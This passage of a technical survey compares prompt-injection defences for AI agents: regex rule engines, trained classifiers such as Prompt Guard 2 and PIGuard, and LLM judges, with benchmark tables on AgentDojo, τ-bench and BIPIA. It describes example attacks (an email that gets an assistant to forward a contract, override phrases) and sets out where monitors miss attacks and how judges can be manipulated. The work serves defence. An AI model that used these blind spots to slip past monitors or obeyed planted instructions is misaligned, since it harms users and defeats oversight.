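A further test used 50 generated business documents, 30 of which contained an injection written in the same tone as the surrounding text. Together, the rules, the alignment method and a third detector that looks for abrupt changes in writing style caught 22 of the 30, but only one of six attempts to extract the system prompt. The style detector caught nothing on its own and caused both false alarms on the 20 clean documents. Adding it to the rules had raised detection from 24 to 30 of 30 on an earlier test set, but Munirathinam had built that set knowing what the detector measured.

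Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found similar problems when they audited their own system, CASCADE. Its stand-alone rule engine cleans and decodes each text before matching it against 93 regular expressions, and had a false-alarm rate of 6.05%. A fuller version combines rules with similarity to 565 reference texts, some of them harmless, and can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Its false-alarm rate was 1.51% counting only blocks and 11.70% counting referrals too. The lower figure is a poor measure of the burden of false alarms, because the system referred 68.5% of all traffic to a person.

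The test texts made the comparison even harder because about two thirds were inside one of five standard wrappers, and the wrapper alone was enough to tell whether a text was an attack. In the audit, the false-alarm rate on the same harmless texts was 3.2% with a wrapper and 21.2% without one.

### Weighing the evidence

A rule engine can add up points instead of raising an alert at any match. In a May 2026 paper, Akinrele and Gowda give 3.6 points to an attempt to cancel earlier instructions, 3.1 to an imitation of a system or developer message, and 2.8 to signs of disguise. Some combinations add extra points. For example, an override phrase (3.6) with a request to encode the output (2.8) gets another 2.0 for the combination, for a total of 8.4. The engine subtracts points if the text appears to discuss attacks for teaching, research or defence.

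That subtraction applies only when no override rule has matched. The restriction makes sense because an attacker could otherwise lower the score by claiming to do research. But it also means that the phrase quoted in the manual would still score 3.6, the same as the phrase in the email. The subtraction helps with text that discusses prompt injection without quoting an example.

Akinrele and Gowda tested these scores mainly by adding them to RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained to classify prompts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the scores raised detection from 43.6% to 45.6% on a set of harmful requests, and from 10.0% to 11.8% on a standard injection benchmark. On the test with NotInject's harmless lookalikes, supplying the score for each kind of evidence separately raised detection from 11.1% to 27.9%, while supplying only the total lowered it slightly. This larger gain is somewhat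 uncertain because RoBERTa's own result varied widely between three training runs.

In the same test, adding yes-or-no flags for suspicious phrases to a classifier based on word frequencies cut the share of attacks it caught from 23.2% to 1.1%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. This is probably because the flags gave more weight to words that NotInject's harmless prompts share with attacks.

### What rules are good for

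Rules classify unfamiliar text poorly, but they have practical advantages that detection rates don't measure, such as speed. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite a delay of 3 to 4 milliseconds for MCP Guardian, which combines a regular-expression filter with other checks. The optional language-model review in their own system took 2.5 seconds per request. But speed depends on the implementation, and Gakh and Bahsi found Rebuff's rule scanner far too slow for what it caught.

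Corll argues that a check that runs on every request should be predictable and easy to inspect, and shouldn't follow instructions in the text it checks. A regular expression meets all of these conditions. It gives the same result every time for the same text, and it can't follow an injected instruction to return a different one. An analyst can also see which words matched. Akinrele and Gowda's engine stores the name of every rule that contributed to a score, so a reviewer can quickly see when an alert came from a quotation in a manual.

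Rules and stored examples are most useful against a campaign whose wording the team already knows. If the stranger sends the same email to 500 employees, the team only needs to find one copy. It can then write a rule for a distinctive sentence or for the address, or add the email to the similarity store, without retraining a model. Vigil and Rebuff can also add attacks to their stores automatically, but a false alarm added this way could cause more false alarms on similar text.

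Munirathinam's package can track how often inputs from each source score just below the threshold, and it temporarily lowers the threshold for a source when this happens repeatedly. In a software test with a threshold of 0.7, ten inputs from one source passed with scores of 0.65. The package then blocked an eleventh input from that source, which scored 0.63, but allowed an input with the same score from another source.

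The same rules work on old traces. In *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows*, Ayenson proposed in 2024 that teams search their logs for signs of malicious use. Elastic, which sells log-search software, suggests watching for a sudden rise in records containing a known override phrase. Such a rise may come from an attack or from a security course that quotes the phrase, so someone still has to read a few of the records. When a team learns of a new campaign, it can search its stored text for earlier copies of the attack and find out which assistants read them. Before letting a proposed rule block anything, the team can also run it over a month of ordinary traffic to count the false alarms.

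## Trained classifiers

A trained classifier replaces handwritten rules with numerical weights fitted to thousands of labelled examples. It can catch a paraphrase that no rule anticipated, but even its developer may not know which features of a text it responds to. Most openly available detectors of this kind are small language models that score a text instead of answering it. Two that appear in many comparisons are ProtectAI v2, which the security company Protect AI released in 2024, and Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025. Both build on Microsoft's DeBERTa family of models.

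### From an email to a score

If a monitor passes the stranger's email to Prompt Guard 2, a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly 400 English words. For longer texts, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel. The highest segment score can serve as the score for the whole text. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* drops everything after the 512th token, so the classifier would miss an injection after that point.

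The model turns each token into a vector, then revises the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the other tokens, weighted by a learned measure of relevance called attention. By the last layer, the vector for "ignore" in the stranger's email can differ from its vector in a security manual, because the surrounding words differ. In principle, this lets a classifier tell an order from a quotation, which a regular expression can't do.

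A final layer reduces all this to two numbers, one for each label. Call them m for "malicious" and b for "benign". A standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = eᵐ / (eᵐ + eᵇ)

If m is 3 and b is −2, the score is about 0.993. In an example from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a short greeting scores 0.001 and an override phrase followed by a harmful request scores 1.000. The monitor compares the score with its threshold, often 0.5.

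*RAISED* (2026) describes an inline setup in which the application replaces any tool output that Prompt Guard 2 flags with a notice that the data was omitted. If an inbox tool returned a morning's emails as one output, the application would therefore discard all of them because of one suspicious message. The check is fairly quick. Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds for 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU, and 19.3 milliseconds for a smaller version of the model.

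### What the labels teach

Developers start with a model that has already learned a good deal about language. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) describes a method in which a smaller network replaces some tokens in ordinary text with plausible alternatives, and the main model learns to spot the replacements. The developers then fine-tune the main model on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. For each text, they compute a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives a text a 0.993 probability of being an attack, the loss is about 0.007 if the text is an attack and about 5 if it is harmless. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

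The labels depend on what a developer counts as an attack. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first Prompt Guard also had a label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. A polite email asking the assistant to forward a contract may therefore fall outside what Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect, even if an agent would obey it.

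A classifier can learn any feature that separates attacks from harmless examples in its training data, including features unrelated to attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises popular public collections because many of their harmless examples are short greetings or factual questions. If words such as "ignore" appear mostly in the attacks, a model can score well by detecting those words, which a keyword rule could do with less compute.

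*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) documented this in an earlier generation of detectors. Its NotInject set consists of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, each containing one to three trigger words. None of the open detectors tested classified more than 60% of the set correctly. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

As a remedy, they first trained a classifier on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. They then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens and added them to the training data. The resulting detector is now better known as PIGuard.

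Some newer models wrongly flag fewer of these prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports NotInject results for several general safety classifiers. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while ShieldGemma flagged none. A detector that never flags anything would also score perfectly here, so these results don't measure how many attacks the classifiers catch. PIGuard was trained to correct a bias towards certain words in ordinary sentences, but it still gave the harmless password confirmation a score of 1.00. That training evidently doesn't teach a classifier what normal tool output looks like.

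### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

Liu's October 2026 comparison tests this directly. It covers fifteen detectors, from DeBERTa classifiers released in 2023 to recent models built for agents, such as Sheltron's *Prompt Guard 68M*. Liu used three sources of test data:

- **AgentDojo.** The replay of 97 tasks gave 339 harmless outputs. A second replay, with three of the benchmark's attack wordings, gave 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones for the detection test.
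- **τ-bench.** This benchmark simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It has no attacks of its own, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write. This gave 584 injected outputs, alongside 1,533 harmless ones.
- **BIPIA.** This older benchmark inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Liu used 2,435 injected texts and 1,200 harmless ones.

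The table gives eight of the results. The two columns on false alarms use each detector's default threshold of 0.5. The last three columns show the share of attacks caught after Liu set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms on that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
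| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M (2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

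The second column is worse than the first because a single flagged output can stop a task. An AgentDojo task produces about 3.5 tool outputs on average. If each had an independent 30.1% chance of a false alarm, about 71% of tasks would contain at least one, close to the 69.1% that Liu found for ProtectAI v2. An agent that makes 20 tool calls per task would need a much lower false-alarm rate per output to be usable.

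A classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose does not predict its rate on agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of the harmless τ-bench outputs. Results on one agent benchmark were a better guide to the other. Liu found a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.67 between false-alarm rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and a value around 0 means they are unrelated.

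For detection, the correlation was only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. With fifteen detectors, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Prismor and Sheltron, for example, nearly swap ranks between AgentDojo and τ-bench. A team that chose PIGuard for its 95.1% detection rate on BIPIA would detect almost no attacks on AgentDojo at the same false-alarm rate.

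PIGuard can partly distinguish injected outputs from harmless ones, even though it caught only 2.1% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks, with false alarms on 20% of the harmless outputs in that set. Limiting false alarms to 1% requires a threshold above the scores of all but five or six of the 585 harmless outputs. Because PIGuard gives some harmless outputs scores close to 1.00, a threshold that high also excludes almost every attack.

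Liu set these thresholds on the same harmless outputs used to measure the result, which favours the detectors. Liu also used only fixed attacks from public benchmarks. An adaptive attacker would lower the detection rates, so Liu treats the measured rates as upper bounds. The false-alarm results don't depend on the attacker.

### Checking what the detectors had seen

PIGuard's results may be uneven because its training data included part of BIPIA. Liu searched the published training data for exact copies of BIPIA's texts and found 1,116 labelled BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the benchmark's training half, and 31% of the harmless emails. The search found none of the attacks in the test half, and the 95.1% in the table comes only from that half. Adding the training half raised the figure only to 97.9%.

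PIGuard had therefore done more than memorise the attack strings. But the test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks, and Liu inserted them into the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard's score is a fair measure of how well it detects that kind of attack in those kinds of documents, but a poor predictor of how well it will detect attacks in a calendar tool's output.

The InjecAgent attacks are a cleaner test of whether training on an attack's wording helps a classifier detect it in a new context. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than as text inside a tool output. In τ-bench, PIGuard did no better on the instructions it had seen, catching 52.1% of the outputs that carried one of them and 55.8% of the outputs that carried one of the nine it had not seen.

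Horizon-Labs did well for a different reason. Its developers publish the script that assembles its training set, and Liu searched five of the public collections it uses and found no exact copies of BIPIA's attacks, AgentDojo's attack templates or InjecAgent's instructions. These collections do share the form of the agent benchmarks, since both consist of documents and tool responses with instructions planted in them.

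Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form. PIGuard's results strongly support this because the τ-bench comparison keeps the form of the text constant. The evidence from Horizon-Labs is weaker because it comes from a single detector, which also has a different underlying model from the others and can take longer inputs. An exact search also misses paraphrases. Liu had only the developers' descriptions of the training data for the other thirteen detectors. Wolf Defender's developers report evaluating it on attacks derived from AgentDojo and don't publish its training data, so its 73.8% on that benchmark deserves more caution than Horizon-Labs' 82.2%.

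### Format, and the attacks that nearly all of them miss

If the form of the text matters so much, reformatting it might improve a detector's results. Liu tested several such changes. AgentDojo supplies tool outputs as YAML, which puts a field name before each value. Removing the field names cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default threshold and left its detection rate about the same. On software documentation, removing HTML and other markup cut its false-alarm rate from 24.6% to 5.6%.

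Sheltron accepts a marker that identifies the source of a text. When Liu marked τ-bench's harmless outputs as tool results instead of "other", the false-alarm rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. A trace that records each message's role already contains this information, so using it takes almost no extra work. If a team drops the role before passing the text to the detector, false alarms could make a good detector seem useless.

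Detectors that were weak to begin with stayed weak after these changes. With the YAML field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. The source marker lowered Sheltron's detection on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1% at the same false-alarm rate. Cleaner formatting removes many easy false alarms, but it may leave the few harmless outputs that score highest, and those determine the threshold.

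The purpose of an attack also affects whether a detector catches it. Every AgentDojo attack in the test tries to make the agent take an action. BIPIA also includes attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, and attacks that make it do an unrelated and usually harmless task. PIGuard, trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of the unrelated-task attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector whose results Liu broke down by attack type caught more than 20%.

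If an injected email makes a bank's assistant tell a joke, the attacker learns that the assistant follows strangers' instructions. A monitor that ignores the joke misses an early warning, though the bank may not care much about the joke itself. The first Prompt Guard's relative success also suggests that dropping the broader injection label made Meta's detector worse at catching some attacks. Across all the BIPIA attacks, the first version caught 36.0% and its larger successor 10.4%. But the change greatly improved results on AgentDojo, where the first version caught 9.5% of the attacks and flagged 31.9% of the harmless outputs, while the successor caught 69.4% and flagged 0.6%.

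### A near-perfect F1 and a third of harmless prompts

Many developers summarise a classifier by its F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A detector that catches 80% of attacks with a precision of 82% has an F1 of about 81%. F1 does not count harmless texts that the detector correctly leaves alone, and it depends on the share of attacks in the test. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), about 66% of the test prompts were attacks, so a rule that flagged everything had a precision of 66%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 79.5%. This was higher than the trained classifier's F1 of 77.9%.

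Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to reveal problems that F1 scores don't show. Besides testing handwritten rules, they trained three classifiers on 27,093 prompts, about half of them attacks. They kept all rewordings of a prompt in the same data split so that no classifier would be tested on a paraphrase of a training example. Their best classifier, a DeBERTa-v3 model, reached an average F1 of 0.988 over five training runs and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts.

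They then ran the classifier on the 1,472 harmless, security-related prompts they had used to test their rules. It flagged 31.4% of the 872 prompts from three public collections and 48.1% of the 600 that Shire and Kim had written to resemble attacks. Mislabelled prompts can't explain these rates. Two people independently checked a sample of 200 from the combined set and gave the same verdict on 199, and the first judged only three not to be harmless.

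Raising the threshold does little to reduce false alarms, because they score as high as real attacks. In one training run, 62.8% of the 1,472 prompts scored below 0.1 and 32.1% scored above 0.9, with few in between. Shire and Kim searched the whole range for a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher and flagged at most 10% of the 872 public prompts. They found none for any of their three classifiers in any training run. At best, the DeBERTa model flagged an average of 22.6% of the public prompts. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either, because it leaves their order unchanged.

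Such errors can arise when a classifier reacts to individual words. The simplest of the three classifiers weighs words and word pairs, and words such as "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" sharply raise its score. It gave 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking, although the requester was trying to prevent attacks. A DeBERTa model's weights are harder to interpret, but its errors fit the same pattern. It flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that contained explicit instruction-like phrasing, such as a request to play a role, and 24.7% of the rest.

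Shire and Kim tried to reduce these false alarms by adding 419 harmless prompts of this kind, which they wrote themselves, to the classifier's training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the test prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A developer who tested only on examples they had written themselves would think the problem was solved. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from the same public sources, which might work better.

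Their results don't prove that every classifier must fail this way. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 8.3% of the public prompts and caught 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test, but it also flagged 41.0% of the written prompts. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2% of the public prompts and caught only 36.9% of the attacks. ProtectAI v2 was the worst of the eight detectors in Liu's table, yet it seems to perform reasonably well on prompts that a user might type.

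### Leaving a dataset out

More generally, a classifier can score very well on familiar data by learning which dataset each text came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, including jailbreaks, injections, attempts to extract hidden information, plain harmful requests and harmless material. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier that recognises the style of the Enron company emails, for example, can label them all harmless without learning anything about attacks.

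The usual test draws the training and test examples from the same datasets, so it doesn't measure how well a classifier works on a new dataset. Fomin trained a simple classifier on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The classifier read the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model. Its AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. With three other language models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

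The averages include large differences between datasets. When Fomin left a dataset out of training, accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1% for jayavibhav, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% for safeguard. A team could not have predicted from the usual scores which of these drops to expect on its own traffic. Fomin also trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from the same internal data, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources changed the results by only −1.75 to +0.7 points.

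This drop may differ in size for detectors that read only text, because Fomin's own classifier reads a model's internals. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* reports a small test of a text classifier. The classifier caught every attack of the two kinds in its training data, but only 18.2% of a third kind, disguised text, which was withheld from training. ProtectAI v2 caught all 300 disguised attacks and about 80% of each of the other two kinds.

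Fomin also tested two released text classifiers without retraining them. ProtectAI v2 flagged 4.2% of harmless texts but caught only 8.0% of indirect injections. A detector from the company deepset caught more than 99.9% of indirect injections but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Liu excluded a deepset classifier from the comparison because it flagged every passage of harmless software documentation.

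ProtectAI v2 caught none of Fomin's plain harmful requests either, but a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, contains no injection, and Protect AI doesn't offer the model as a filter for harmful content. The same distinction matters for a result in *GuardNet* (2026), where ProtectAI v2's F1 fell from 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on an unseen set called JBB-Behaviors. *GuardNet* treats the drop as evidence of memorisation, but JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half of them harmful, with no jailbreak wrapped around them, so a detector looking for injected instructions could score zero there without having memorised anything.

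A milder version of the problem seems to appear in Protect AI's own figures. ProtectAI v2's precision was 99.92% on its evaluation data but 91.59% on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside its training set. Its detection rate hardly changed, so nearly all the deterioration came from false alarms.

### How far a good result travels

The case for optimism rests mainly on four detectors: Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and the two Prompt Guard 2 models. On both agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, they flagged less than 1% of harmless outputs at their default thresholds and caught more than half of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The benchmarks have different authors, tools and formats, so it's unlikely that all four detectors did well on both by chance. Classifiers from 2023 and 2024 did far worse in the same test. Teams that screen an agent's tool outputs for planted commands now have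 usable open detectors, at least against attackers who don't adapt.

On a pessimistic reading, nobody can yet say how well even these detectors will do on a new kind of text. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate on a private set of English jailbreaks. At the same false-alarm rate, Liu found that it caught 69.4% of attacks on AgentDojo, 57.9% on τ-bench and 10.4% on BIPIA. Meta attributes most of the improvement over the first version to a change in the training loss that penalises overconfidence on harmless examples. That may well be right for jailbreaks, but the improvement didn't carry over to attacks hidden in emails and tables. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, also missed more than 60% of the BIPIA attacks.

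Both readings are compatible and suggest how to choose a detector. A team can start with false alarms, since these were fairly consistent across agent benchmarks and are easy to measure. It only needs to run candidate detectors over its own harmless tool outputs and count how many tasks each would stop. Measuring detection takes more work, because the team has to plant attacks in those outputs with several purposes, including changing an answer and causing unauthorised actions.

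Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on examples from the application it will protect. Shire and Kim's experiment suggests taking the harmless examples from real traffic instead of writing them. Even then, Sheltron recommends treating its own classifier's output as a signal for other systems and enforcing permissions at the point where the agent acts. In the email example, a rule that the assistant can't send contracts to unknown addresses would still apply if the classifier gave the stranger's message a score of 0.001.

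## Language models as judges of traces

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model asked whether a text or trace contains an attack. It can read an email together with the user's request, the assistant's earlier steps and its answer. In the email example, if the user had told the assistant to send suppliers any contract they ask for, a supplier's request for one would be routine, even if it used the same words as the stranger's. A classifier that scores the email alone can't tell the two cases apart. AgentSight used such a judge to assess whether a coding agent's behaviour fitted its task.

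### From a span to a verdict

Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes how one tracing platform runs a judge model. A team writes a prompt with a question and blanks, and chooses which parts of a span fill the blanks. Langfuse completes the prompt for each span and sends it to the judge model. The model returns a number, a category or a true-or-false label, with its reasoning, and Langfuse attaches the result to the span. If the model supports images or audio, Langfuse can send those too.

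A Langfuse judge receives only the span it is judging, not that span's siblings or children. In the email example, the second `chat` span is therefore the best one to judge, because it contains the request, the emails and the call that sends the contract. The `invoke_agent` span would contain the emails only if the application had copied them there.

A true-or-false label gives the team no threshold to adjust. Liu got a finer score by asking a yes-or-no question and reading the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers:

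score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60, the score is 0.33. Some hosted models don't return these probabilities. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) instead asked the judge to write a probability in its answer, though they note that the two methods are not equivalent.

### Scoring a sample after the fact

Langfuse redesigned its setup for production evaluations in August 2026 (Wochinger, 2026, *Set up production evaluations with ease*). An evaluator defines how to score a span, and a rule uses filters and a sampling rate to select which incoming spans to score. A team can also check how many spans a rule would have matched over the past week and run a judge on selected older spans (Langfuse, *Evaluate Production Traffic*).

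Other platforms offer similar tools. Datadog has a ready-made template for detecting prompt injection and can run a judge on a span, a trace or a session. MLflow's *Automatic Evaluation* describes judges that run in the background without delaying trace recording. LangChain's platform waits until a conversation is idle before judging its history, and lets teams cap their spending.

Cost is the main reason to sample. Langfuse estimates that a typical verdict costs 1 to 10 US cents, so judging a million spans would cost $10,000 to $100,000. A 10% sample, the rate in LangChain's example, would cost a tenth of that but leave 90% of the matching traces unjudged. A team could also vary the rate by tool, judging every output of `read_inbox`, which can include messages from strangers, and sampling the outputs of tools that return only the company's own data.

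Changes to the monitoring setup can alter the number of alerts even if the attacks stay the same. If a Langfuse evaluator uses the project's default model, changing that default also changes the judge. Langfuse has scheduled its older evaluators, which evaluate whole traces, to stop producing results on its cloud service after November 16, 2026.

### Two small judges with the user's request

Liu tested two small judges alongside the fifteen classifiers in the October 2026 comparison. Each judge received the user's request and one tool output, and had to decide whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. Its instructions were to answer "No" for descriptions of procedures and for ordinary requests between people. These exceptions should prevent many false alarms, but they might also cover the stranger's email if he wrote it like a note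 to a colleague.

The table shows the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Best small classifier | 82.2% (Horizon-Labs) | 100.0% (Horizon-Labs) | 95.1% (PIGuard) |

On each agent benchmark, both judges did better than at least nine of the fifteen classifiers but worse than the best one. The Llama result on AgentDojo is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%, because a few high-scoring harmless outputs determine its threshold. Memorisation can't explain the result, because the model's training data predates AgentDojo.

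Giving the same context to Sheltron, a small classifier, made it less effective. When Liu put the user's request in Sheltron's input segment for the user's goal, the detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's developers don't document this use, so the model may never have learned to use a request.

Both judges also largely missed injections that ask for a harmless, unrelated task, such as telling a joke. Neither caught more than 20% of these on BIPIA. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's own question. Liu didn't vary the judges' instructions, so the results don't show how far those instructions caused these gaps. They may well explain the misses on altered answers, since an altered answer isn't clearly a new task. They explain the misses on harmless tasks less well, because they did cover tasks the user hadn't requested.

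### One model, four sets of instructions

Fomin measured how much the judge's instructions matter by giving Llama 3.1 8B four different prompts. The test used 10,054 texts from three collections of indirect injections and three collections of harmless material.

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question, no examples | 11.0% | 1.4% |
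| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack more than doubled detection and also reduced false alarms, so it helped the judge distinguish attacks from harmless text. The analyst role seems mostly to have made the judge more likely to flag any text. With that prompt, it flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which would make it useless for the email assistant. A team can therefore infer very little about a product's detection rate from the fact that it uses an LLM judge.

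The structure of the judge's answer also affects detection. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* describes a judge that must classify the user's intent, assess the possible harm and criticise its own draft verdict before giving a final one. In the paper's tests, this format gave a higher F1 than OpenAI's jailbreak-detection prompt with every model. Adding the models' built-in reasoning to this format lowered F1.

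### Stronger judges

Larger models often do much better than Liu's two judges, though not on every test. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Singapore's government technology agency, used 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots and 159 generated attacks. A judge built on Gemini 3 Flash caught 146 attacks and raised 37 false alarms. Meta's Prompt Guard also raised 37 false alarms but caught only 25 attacks. GPT-5.1 caught 125 with three false alarms. Many of the attacks presented harmful requests as fiction or research, a tactic that the judge's instructions explicitly covered and that Prompt Guard isn't designed to detect.

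In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) added clauses to commercial contracts, instructing an automated reviewer to give a false answer or omit information. The Horizon-Labs classifier, which had flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, flagged 15.4% of 683 ordinary contracts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 38.0% of the attacks, more than any of the other ten classifiers. Two Claude models working in sequence caught 90.0% of the attacks with no false alarms. The same team wrote the attacks and the judge's instructions, which may have favoured the judges, but the result shows that a judge can detect attempts to alter an answer.

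In a less encouraging test by Lan and colleagues in October 2026, GPT-5.5 caught 82.9% of the attacks in a set of 47,611 texts, with a false-alarm rate of 13.0%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 8.4%, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 1.2%. About 97% of the harmless texts came from PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim's benchmark, which includes prompts that resemble attacks. Judges evidently have some of the same trouble with such prompts as classifiers do.

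The same test suggests that the blind spot for unrelated tasks is smaller in stronger models. GPT-5.5 missed 7,163 attacks. Even if all of them were among the 36,075 from BIPIA, it caught at least 80% of the BIPIA attacks. Liu's Qwen judge caught 16.6% of its BIPIA attacks at the default threshold, though it raised far fewer false alarms. Lan and colleagues don't report results by type of attack, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

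A newer model can be a worse judge. In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models judge the same 450 texts. GPT-4o missed 11.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.1% of the harmless texts, while the later GPT-5.1 missed 16.9% and flagged 7.2%. GPT-4o missed 21.4% of the attacks involving tools, while a small DeBERTa classifier missed none of them.

### The judge reads the attacker's text

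An injection in the text a judge reads can influence its verdict, just as it can influence the assistant the judge monitors. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that attacker-written text can change the verdicts of current judges, and that the effects vary widely by model and task. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks on two older judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, succeeded 25% to 46% of the time.

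**Separating instructions from data.** Langfuse recommends putting fixed instructions in the system message and changing data in the user message. Heimann and colleagues also enclosed each contract excerpt in tags. Such markings make injection harder but don't rule it out, as David C argues about similar measures.

A strict output format lets software reject anything else the judge produces. Heimann and colleagues required an answer in a fixed structure with a true-or-false field, and Liu read only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". An attacker's text can still cause the judge to return a wrong "No" in the correct format.

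**Failing closed.** In a fifth prompt, Fomin asked the judge to reason step by step. On attack texts, the answer always ran out of space before reaching a verdict. A monitor that treats a missing verdict as "harmless" would have passed every one of those attacks. It should fail closed, which means raising an alert or holding the step until a valid verdict arrives. On recorded traces, failing closed may only require searching for failed evaluations. Langfuse gives these the status "Error", so a search limited to positive verdicts would miss them. Failing closed is more disruptive inline, where an outage at the judge's provider would stop the application.

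In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, committees of different judge models were the most effective defence. Attacks succeeded 39% of the time against three models and 19% against seven. But seven judges require seven model calls, and adding judges doesn't reliably improve detection of ordinary attacks. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, every combination of four models did worse than the best three of its members.

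### Seconds instead of milliseconds

Lan and colleagues measured an average of 3.9 seconds per verdict for GPT-5.5, including network time, and 0.044 seconds for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model running locally. With one inline check per tool call, an agent that makes 20 calls would wait about 78 seconds for GPT-5.5 and less than one second for Prompt Guard 2. The judge's delay is easier to accept when there is one check per user message. Singapore's public-service chatbots use a judge built on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which takes about 1.5 seconds, according to *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*.

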